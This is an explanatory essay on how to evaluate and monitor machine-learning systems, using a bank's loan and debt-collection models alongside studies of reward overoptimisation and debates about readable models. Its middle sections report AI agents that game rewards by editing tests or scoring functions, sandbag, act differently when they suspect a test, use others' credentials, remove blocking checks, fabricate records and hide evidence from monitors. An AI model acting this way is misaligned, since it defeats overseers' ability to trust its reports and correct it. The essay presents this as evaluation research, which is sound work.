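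Because people can't read thousands of answers a day, organisations often use a second language model to grade them. But the grader can drift too. *Who Drifted* addresses this problem. Suppose the grader approved 92% of the answers from a bank's customer-service agent last month and approves 88% this month. Either the agent has got worse or the grader has become stricter. To find out, the bank could have the grader mark 500 old answers again. If it now approves fewer of them, the grader has changed. This takes little computing, but people must also grade the old answers if the bank wants to know which version of the grader is right.

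### Frequent updates

Participants in the NIST workshops also had trouble keeping up with vendors that release new versions quickly. Updating a model is the usual remedy for drift, but each update outdates some of what people know about the model.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis, then enters the same details for another patient after an update and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because adding training data can make a model less accurate, overall or for particular groups. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, the copies can also start to give different results for the same details.

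Updates also undermine users' skill at judging when to trust a model. A loan officer may have learned to double-check the scores of self-employed applicants, but after an update the model may be unreliable on different cases. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until the users adjusted.

An update can have this effect even if it improves the model. Suppose the old version judges 9,580 of 10,000 loans correctly and the new one judges 9,650 correctly. The new version might correct 170 old mistakes and make 100 new ones, and the officers won't expect any of the 100. Developers can train the new version to avoid mistakes that the old one didn't make, but they may have to give up some of the gain in accuracy.

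Frequent updates also make monitoring harder. If the bank retrains its model every month, each version approves 1,000 loans, with about 20 expected defaults. By the time the bank learns how January's version performed, it has replaced the model 12 times. It can still measure how well its monthly retraining works on average, but it will have little evidence about the version in use.

Pooling the results of several versions can hide a bad one. Suppose a bank predicts 100 defaults over a period, 40 under the old version of its model and 60 under the new, and 130 occur. The overall ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 1.3. Both versions may be somewhat wrong, or the old one may be exactly right and the new one may have a ratio of 1.5. The bank can tell which only if it logged the version with every prediction. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update also have a named approver,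 an audit trail and a plan for returning to the previous version, and that retraining follow an investigation instead of being automatic.

The bank can also keep the old version running in the background and record its scores for the same applicants. A year later, it can compare the two versions on the loans it made, but not on the applicants it refused. Or it can update less often. With two updates a year, each version would approve 6,000 loans with about 120 expected defaults, enough for the action limits the reviewer set for the larger loans. However, the bank would sometimes be using a model it already knows is slightly out of date.

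## Measuring systems trained by reward

The fourth premise of the argument for indirect oversight is that training has not shaped the system to satisfy the measure instead of the purpose behind it. The loan model can't change the labels in its file, so it can break this premise only by fitting a poor label, as the hospital algorithm did with health costs. A system trained by reward acts on the people or machines that produce its reward, so it has many more ways to raise that reward without doing what anyone wanted.

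### Expected return

The usual measure for such a system is its expected return. The return is the total reward from one complete case, and the expected return is the average over all the cases the policy would meet in use:

expected return = average of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. Designers often multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

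Suppose the late-payment system's policy for a £100 instalment is to send a text, wait two weeks, and phone anyone who still hasn't paid. The text is free and the call costs £4. If 60% of customers pay after the text and half of the rest pay after the call, the expected return is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 − 4) = £78.40

The bank doesn't know these percentages in advance and may not be able to work them out from old cases. The same 15,000 old loans could test any loan model, because the model doesn't change the loans it scores. But the late-payment system's actions partly determine which situations it has to handle next. If staff always phoned on day five and the new policy is to wait until day 30, the bank has no record of anyone who went 30 days without a call, so even a very large file of old cases can't show what such a customer would do.

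Small departures also add up over a long case. Suppose a system has a 1% chance at each step of doing something that leads to a situation unlike any in the records. If each case has 50 steps, about 40% of cases will include at least one such situation.

### Simulations and live trials

The bank could build a simulator, train the policy on some simulated groups of customers, and test it on others. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly tested their machine-discovered learning rule in environments that had played no part in its discovery. Success in an unseen environment is good evidence that the policy hasn't just memorised the ones it trained on. But the test still depends on the assumptions people wrote into the simulator. If the simulated customers never get annoyed, a policy that sends 30 texts a day may do very well in every group.

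A limited live trial avoids this problem by using real customers. The bank could randomly assign 1,000 late payers, half to the new policy and half to the old one. If rewards typically vary by about £60 from one customer to the next, the difference between the two averages will have a margin of error of about £7. Reducing the margin to £3 would take about 3,100 customers in each group. If the new policy is bad, everyone in its group will be treated badly, so the bank should decide beforehand what result would stop the trial early.

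### Estimates from logged data

The bank can sometimes estimate how a new policy would do without running it, by reweighting the logged results of an old one. Suppose that, for one kind of customer, the old system chose at random between texting (action A) 80% of the time and phoning (action B) 20%. Measured in tens of pounds, the mean reward in a log of 100 cases was 1 for the 80 texts and 2 for the 20 calls.

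A proposed policy would text 20% of the time and phone 80% of the time. To estimate its average reward, the bank weights each logged case by the new probability of its action divided by the old one. Each text gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each call gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4:

estimated reward = (80 × 0.25 × 1 + 20 × 4 × 2) / 100 = 1.8

The old policy averaged 1.2, so the new one looks 50% better. However, the estimate depends mostly on 20 phone calls. If one of them had brought in 5 more, the estimate would have risen by 0.2, while the same change to a text would have added about 0.01. A standard formula gives the number of ordinary cases that would be about as informative:

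(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325 ≈ 31

The bank's 100 logged cases give only about as much precision as 31 cases collected under the new policy would.

The loss is much larger when a case involves several decisions, because the weights multiply. With the same probabilities at each of five steps, a case with five calls would get a weight of 4⁵, or 1,024, and 10,000 logged cases would be worth about 28.

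The method also needs a suitable log. If the old system never made home visits, no weighting can show how well visits work. If staff used their own judgement to choose whom to phone and didn't record why, the calls may have gone to people who were about to pay anyway. The occasional random choices that designers build into a learning system therefore also help reviewers, as long as the log includes the probability of each action.

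### Why the training reward can't be the independent check

Suppose the developers report that training raised the average reward from £58 to £75. Some of that increase may be luck, because training keeps whatever happened to score well. The bank can correct for that by testing the finished policy on new customers.

Testing the policy on new customers won't help if the reward itself is wrong. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the policy presses people into taking out expensive loans elsewhere. The new customers will take out such loans too, and the average reward might be £74, which would be an accurate estimate of how much the policy collects in two weeks. But if the bank also added up what each customer paid over the following year, it might find that the average had fallen from £900 to £850, because some of those customers could no longer keep up with their payments.

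The loan label "defaulted within 12 months" also left out things the bank cared about. Such omissions are more dangerous in a reward because training searches for actions that raise it, and the easiest one to find may be an action that raises the reward without serving the intended purpose.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin and the underlying ideas to earlier authors, including the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The fraudulent accounts at Wells Fargo are an example of the law among people.

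The best-known form of the problem in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. NIST describes it as a risk that developers must design training tasks to prevent.

In 2017, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched clips of its attempts and picked the better ones, and their choices determined the reward. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judged honestly, and clips with a higher reward did look better to them, but they would have needed a second camera to see the fault.

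### Optimising a learned reward too far

Chatbot developers often can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure what happens when a model is trained too much to score well on such a proxy.

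Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

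They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, is simpler: the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1) / n

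With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then lowers the score. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n.

| Answers the proxy chooses from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
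| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The proxy's own score would keep rising down the table. Someone who saw only that score would choose from 22,000 answers and get results no better than from choosing among six.

The real curves had this shape, rising and then falling. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

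One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, scoring it at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. But its highest score, 0.55, went to an answer about potholes that the proxy picked from 30,000, though most people would probably prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold labels and what people want, so the true problem is likely larger than the one they measured.

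Gao and colleagues think the gold scores fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still improves them, but by only half as much as the proxy score rises.

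A partial remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. Under the researchers' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total optimisation into k rounds would add βd ln(k) to the final gold score, so going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to 16. The researchers based this calculation on simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

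"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy reward. The paper considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Some newer methods train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them. The researchers used GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

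Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL, they derive a best achievable gain roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln(M) and K)

They then repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold scores followed the formula closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

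By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also gives developers a rule for when to stop, since K should grow only as fast as ln(M). Optimising further without more data risks making the answers worse. But Aouad and colleagues tested this only by selecting or reweighting existing answers, with a model in place of human judges, and left tests with people and full training for later.

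### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking became more noticeable once developers began training language models on tasks that a program can check, such as making code pass its tests. An agent can pass by solving the problem, but it may also be able to find the answers or change the tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both come from the same base model, but R1-Zero had much heavier reinforcement learning. The gap in rates suggests that training by reward is a cause, though the two models differ in other ways.

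In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark gives AI agents 25 scenarios and measures how often they exploit a weakness in the scoring without completing the task. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, publishes the results and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private work for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

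The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has a similar test called CheatBench. The table combines the CheatBench results from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* with the Gray Swan figures from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
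| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| xAI Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% |
| Google Gemini | 62.8% (version 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok or Gemini on both tests, but it cheated more than twice as often on CheatBench as on the other test. The rate depends on which shortcuts a test offers and how tempting they are, so neither figure is Opus's cheating rate in general.

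The decimals in Gray Swan's results also suggest more precision than 25 scenarios can provide. One instance of cheating in 25 runs would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% presumably comes from running each scenario many times. Repeated runs of one scenario are likely to resemble each other, like the 4,000 brain recordings from seven people in the Kaggle competition. The imprecision matters little when comparing 1% with 50%, but a lot when comparing 0.8% with 4.1%.

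Even the best rate isn't negligible for a busy agent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If a company's agents had 1,000 opportunities a day and cheated in 0.8% of them, they would cheat eight times a day.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the test or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled the violations. Because it probably missed some, the institute treats its counts as minimums. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model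 tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, so at least some of the cheating did not come from misunderstanding the rules. The institute warns that cheating could become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

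### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often identify their situation as a possible test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

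This affects the second premise, that tested cases are informative about untested ones. The loan model receives the same kind of inputs in a test as in use. A language model's weights may be just as fixed, but its input includes the whole situation, and details such as an invented company or an oddly convenient password can reveal that it is being tested.

Suppose a model never cheats when it suspects a test and cheats 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 80% of tests, its measured cheating rate will be 2%. If it suspects only 10% of real tasks, it will cheat on 9% of them. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the 2% more precise.

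Models can behave worse when they identify a situation as a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "respecting warnings" and in roughly similar situations from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

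The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, a reviewer evidently can't correct for models' awareness of tests by assuming that they always behave somewhat worse in real use.

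The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use. A buyer could therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but should be much more careful about using it to predict how often the chosen model will ignore a warning.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could hide a dangerous ability during testing, because someone told it to or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic adds that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. The company now bases some test scenarios on real internal records to make them more realistic. This should help, but OpenAI has found that scenarios that seem real to one generation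 of models can look artificial to the next.

### Measures kept out of training

If the reward can't be the check, the bank needs at least one measure that training doesn't use. For the late-payment system, the bank could count complaints, or use credit records to see how many customers borrowed elsewhere within three months. Training can still affect these numbers, but it doesn't select for behavior that improves them at customers' expense.

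A measure can also influence training through developers' decisions. OpenAI watches for signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is sensible, but if developers kept adjusting training until the warnings stopped, they might produce a system that still misbehaves without triggering them. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may already be accidentally training models to hide evidence of their actions from monitors. The bank should therefore keep one measure that nobody looks at until the policy is finished.

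Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine when a system could safely receive rewards based on hidden test data. They consider a system that gains reward equal to any fall in its loss on the data and loses reward equal to any rise. If the loss goes from 0.5 to 0.4, back to 0.5 and down to 0.4 again, the rewards are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the overall improvement of 0.1. If the designers reward falls but ignore rises, the total is 0.2, and the system can keep earning more by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

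The researchers prove that, with the symmetrical reward, the total can exceed the true improvement by at most twice the largest error the test set gives for any model the system could reach. The guarantee becomes useless if the system can memorise the test cases. When the researchers let a system train directly on 24 of them, it appeared to improve by 2.39 while its true performance got worse by 1.50. The proof also doesn't show that people want a lower loss. It protects against exploiting a small sample, but not against a policy that collects money quickly by driving customers into debt.

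### Several independent measures

As with the loan model, extra measures help little if they all depend on the same records. But if each of three measures has a 30% chance of missing a harmful policy, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to catch agents cheating on programming problems: running held-out tests that the agent hadn't seen, checking whether it had edited the test files, and asking a language model to judge its work. They also had people review the results. The language model was very good at spotting clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little, so a held-out test is not necessarily the best check. In this study, a reader of the agent's work could recognise a shortcut without reading the agent's parameters.

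Different kinds of misbehaviour also need different tests. In another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, attackers hid instructions in material the AI had to read. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A buyer who knew only that an agent had a low rate of reward hacking could not have judged how easily strangers could take control of it.

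When a measure reveals cheating, developers can often remove the opportunity for it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by about 88% without making the models worse at honest work. An organisation that uses agents could do the same, for example by preventing them from editing the tests that check their code, but such changes block only the shortcuts people know about.

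### Evidence from real use

Real work provides the most relevant evidence and contains fewer clues that someone is running a test. OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of agents. In one case, a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this instruction to security alerts too and turned them off. A tester would have had trouble anticipating that misunderstanding.

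OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has several models continue from the same point, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But an agent may take a step that nobody took in the original session, so another language model simulates the result of that step, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the session. If the simulated result contains an inconsistency, the agent may detect that the situation isn't real.

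Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work, because the agents choose the worst situations they can find.

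For the late-payment system, real use mostly means the customers in the live trial. Suppose the new policy drives one customer in 200 to an expensive lender they would not otherwise have used. Among 500 customers, that is two or three people. If 5% of late payers go to such lenders anyway, the bank will expect about 25 in each group and won't notice two or three more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the bank would need about 31,000 customers in each group. It could reach that number by expanding the trial in stages and checking credit records at each one, but by then the policy would have led about 155 people to take out expensive loans.

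## Whether good performance is reason enough to rely on a model

Suppose the bank's neural network has passed every check so far. It predicted defaults well on later loans, it stayed calibrated for a year, and no group's results reached an action limit. Whether the bank now has enough reason to rely on it depends on what those results are meant to support. People make three different claims:

1. Performance measures can expose a bad model.
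2. Good results justify using a model in general for a particular task.
3. Good results justify a decision about one person.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The reviewer's finding that the network underestimated the risk of self-employed borrowers was good evidence that measures can expose a fault. But the reviewer looked at that group only because a loan officer happened to mention irregular pay, so a network with no bad results may still have faults that nobody thought to look for. The finding also does not establish whether the bank may refuse Tom because of his score.

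### A face classifier that scored 89.5%

A clear example is Wu and Zhang's (2016) claim that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* contains both their original study and their answer to its critics. They collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, and labelled 730 of them criminals and 1,126 non-criminals. They divided the photographs into ten parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after training it on the other nine.

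The best model, a neural network, classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly. Labeling everyone a non-criminal would have been correct for 60.7%. The network's AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks people, was 0.954. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) mistakenly takes this to mean that the network was correct about 95% of the time.

Wu and Zhang then gave the photographs random labels and repeated the experiment. Accuracy fell to 48%. This was a sensible check, because if test photographs had leaked into the training data, the models could have scored well even on meaningless labels. But the check doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that only a real difference between the two sets of faces could explain the original accuracy.

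The police had supplied or published the criminals' photographs. The others came from the internet, and organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of them for their websites. Random labels break the link between label and source as well as any link between label and face, so a network that had learned only to recognise the source would also have fallen to about 50% accuracy.

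The researchers cropped the photographs to the face, evened out the brightness, and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. With the heaviest noise, the network's accuracy fell to 76.9%. Models that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost less accuracy, so camera traces probably don't explain the whole result.

But the sources could differ in other ways. A man posing for his firm's website may look more relaxed than one having an official ID photograph taken. Wu and Zhang acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for slight differences in expression or for social class, and they expected that controlling for class would lower accuracy.

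Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily differences between photo sources can produce a high score. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another collection, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It classified 95.9% of the rest correctly. They then tried it on 689 photographs from a third collection, of people who had probably never been convicted of anything, and it labelled 63% of them criminals.

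The researchers could discover this fault without understanding the classifier's rule, so the experiment supports the claim that measures can expose a bad model. But they needed photographs from a new source, because the held-out photographs came from the same two collections as the training data and did not reveal the fault.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study of this kind in which the images for each label come from a different source. They think a more convincing test would use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cut from the same group photograph.

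### Shortcuts and hospital X-rays

The mugshot classifier is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that goes with the right answer in its data but not elsewhere. In a well-known medical case from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helped them predict pneumonia because about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed the disease, compared with about 1% from another.

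Suppose a test contains 1,000 X-rays from each of these two hospitals. A rule that ranked every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second would have an AUC of 0.79 without using any information about the patients' lungs. It would be useless within either hospital. Zech's team found that a network trained on X-rays from both did worse at a third hospital system, as expected if it had partly relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

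Testing a model at a new site is a good way to find shortcuts, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, for example, a network that recognises portable scanners may do well at all of them. But it could fail when a hospital starts using portable scanners for everyone.

### Different models with the same score

In 2020 a team at Google led by Alexander D'Amour identified a related problem, which they called underspecification. The training data and the test score may not determine which model training produces. The team trained groups of models with the same code and data but different random starting values. The models in each group scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use unusual or deliberately altered cases. For example, models that detected eye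 disease almost equally well on ordinary images could differ much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Suppose the bank trains two networks in this way, and each is wrong about 420 of the 10,000 smaller loans, an accuracy of 95.8%. If they share 200 of these mistakes, they still disagree about 440 borrowers. Whether one of those borrowers would have received a loan depends on a random number that the bank chose arbitrarily.

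The networks may also react differently to new conditions. If the reviewer raises every applicant's rent by 20%, one network's average predicted risk might go from 2% to 2.5% and the other's from 2% to 6%. This wouldn't show which network is right, but the bank would learn that it can't tell from the old loans either. The bank could also score each new applicant with several such networks and send the cases where they disagree to a loan officer.

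### London's case for tested accuracy

One response to these failures is to refuse to rely on any model that people can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London argued against this in 2019, at least for medicine, on the grounds that evidence of benefit can be enough to justify using a model, as it is for a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

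Treatments backed by convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible when treating breast cancer, because in theory this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because cancer and death were both more common in this group than in the comparison group.

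Doctors' own judgement is not very transparent either, and London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overrate that judgement relative to statistical methods. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". For example, if a readable model finds 80 of 100 cancers and an unreadable one finds 90, choosing the readable one leaves ten more people undiagnosed.

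This is a strong argument, but it applies only to models tested about as carefully as drugs. London wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy. Hospitals should also compare it with existing care in prospective trials and keep checking it afterwards. By this standard, Epic's own figures were not a good enough reason for hundreds of hospitals to adopt its first sepsis model.

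Work on predicting pneumonia deaths shows where London and the defenders of readable models disagree. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care might have sent those patients home. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

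London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. That seems correct, but someone has to notice the mistake before it kills anyone, which is much easier with a model that shows a weight for asthma. With an unreadable network, the hospital would have had to think of comparing patients with and without asthma.

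Critics of London also argue that a readable model may be better for patients even if it is less accurate by itself, because doctors can tell when to overrule it. Suppose that among 1,000 patients a network makes 80 mistakes and a readable model makes 100. If doctors catch 10 of the network's mistakes and 40 of the readable model's, and add none of their own, 70 patients get a wrong diagnosis with the network and 60 with the readable model.

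A hospital can check whether this happens by measuring how well doctors do with each model. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) discuss the related goal of complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They report that researchers still struggle to achieve it, and point out that a very poor doctor and a very poor model could achieve it and still perform badly together.

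### Durán's reliability indicators

London would give tested accuracy priority over explanation. Durán agrees that people can rely on a model without seeing how it works, but denies that accuracy is enough. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) first developed this idea for computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than any person could check. They argued that scientists may believe a simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

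Durán has since extended it to machine learning. On this view, people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. The evidence that an algorithm is reliable comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which fall into three groups.

| Kind of indicator | What it might mean for the bank's network |
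|---|---|
| Technical performance | It predicts defaults well on later loans, and retrained versions give similar results. |
| Scientific practice | Its inputs and its definition of default fit what experts know about why people fail to repay. |
| Social processes | Outsiders have repeated the tests, and the bank has answered their objections. |

The second row is close to what US bank regulators call conceptual soundness. It is also Durán's main reason for rejecting the face classifier. Even if every photograph had come from the same source, the classifier would still have had no connection to what researchers know about crime, and whether someone is a criminal depends partly on the law.

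Bowyer and colleagues also argue that high accuracy can't justify a label that makes little sense. They imagine a person's face before the person thinks of committing a crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. Anyone who trains a classifier must decide which of these pictures to label "criminal", but nothing in the face changes at any of those moments.

Durán's example of the social processes is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, a particular danger for people with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported their original idea. Doctors therefore learned from the debate which patients might be at risk, which they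 could not have learned from a single accuracy figure.

Social processes such as peer review can fail too. A later study that claimed 97% accuracy at recognising criminals' faces passed peer review, although all its photos of criminals came from one set of mugshots and those of everyone else came from other collections. One of its authors later told Bowyer and colleagues that the study's authors had agreed to retract it. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict. The list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a model than for deciding when the bank has enough evidence to use it.

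### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She also argued that when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, such as missed payments and years in a job, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as a complex one. If many models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

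A readable model also has practical advantages. Staff are more likely to notice a wrong input if they can see how much it affects the result, and a refused applicant can check the calculation.

London objects to giving up accuracy, so the objection has no force for tasks where Rudin is right that a readable model is just as accurate. The two disagree mostly about the size of the gap in accuracy, which an organisation can measure for its own task. In the bank's test, the neural network made £1.10 million more than the three-number model on employees and £0.72 million less on self-employed people. But a model that uses only three numbers is a weak comparison, and a readable model with ten well-chosen inputs might have closed much of the gap on employees.

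The performance gap between readable and unreadable models is likely to be larger for images, text or long lists of transactions, because a single pixel or payment means little by itself. Revolut's larger models, for example, did much better than its smaller ones at credit scoring. It seems fair to ask anyone who proposes an unreadable model for important decisions to build a good readable one first and show how much worse it performs.

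### The limits of explanations produced after the fact

Many organisations try to avoid this choice by explaining an unreadable model's outputs with a second method. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends such methods as scientific tools but lists serious problems with them, including Rudin's objection that they only approximate what the model does. Suppose the bank explains its network with a short set of rules that gives the same decision for 95% of 10,000 applicants. The other 500 would get an explanation that doesn't match their decision.

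Another common method, SHAP, gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. It starts from a comparison case, here an applicant with low debt and no missed payments, and replaces that applicant's figures with Tom's one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's share is the average change in the output when its figure is replaced. Suppose one bank refuses only applicants who have both high debt and missed payments, and a stricter bank refuses anyone with either. Tom has both, so both banks refuse him.

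| | Refuses only for both problems | Refuses for either problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share due to debt | 50% | 50% |
| Share due to missed payments | 50% | 50% |
| Decision if Tom pays off his debt | Accept | Refuse |

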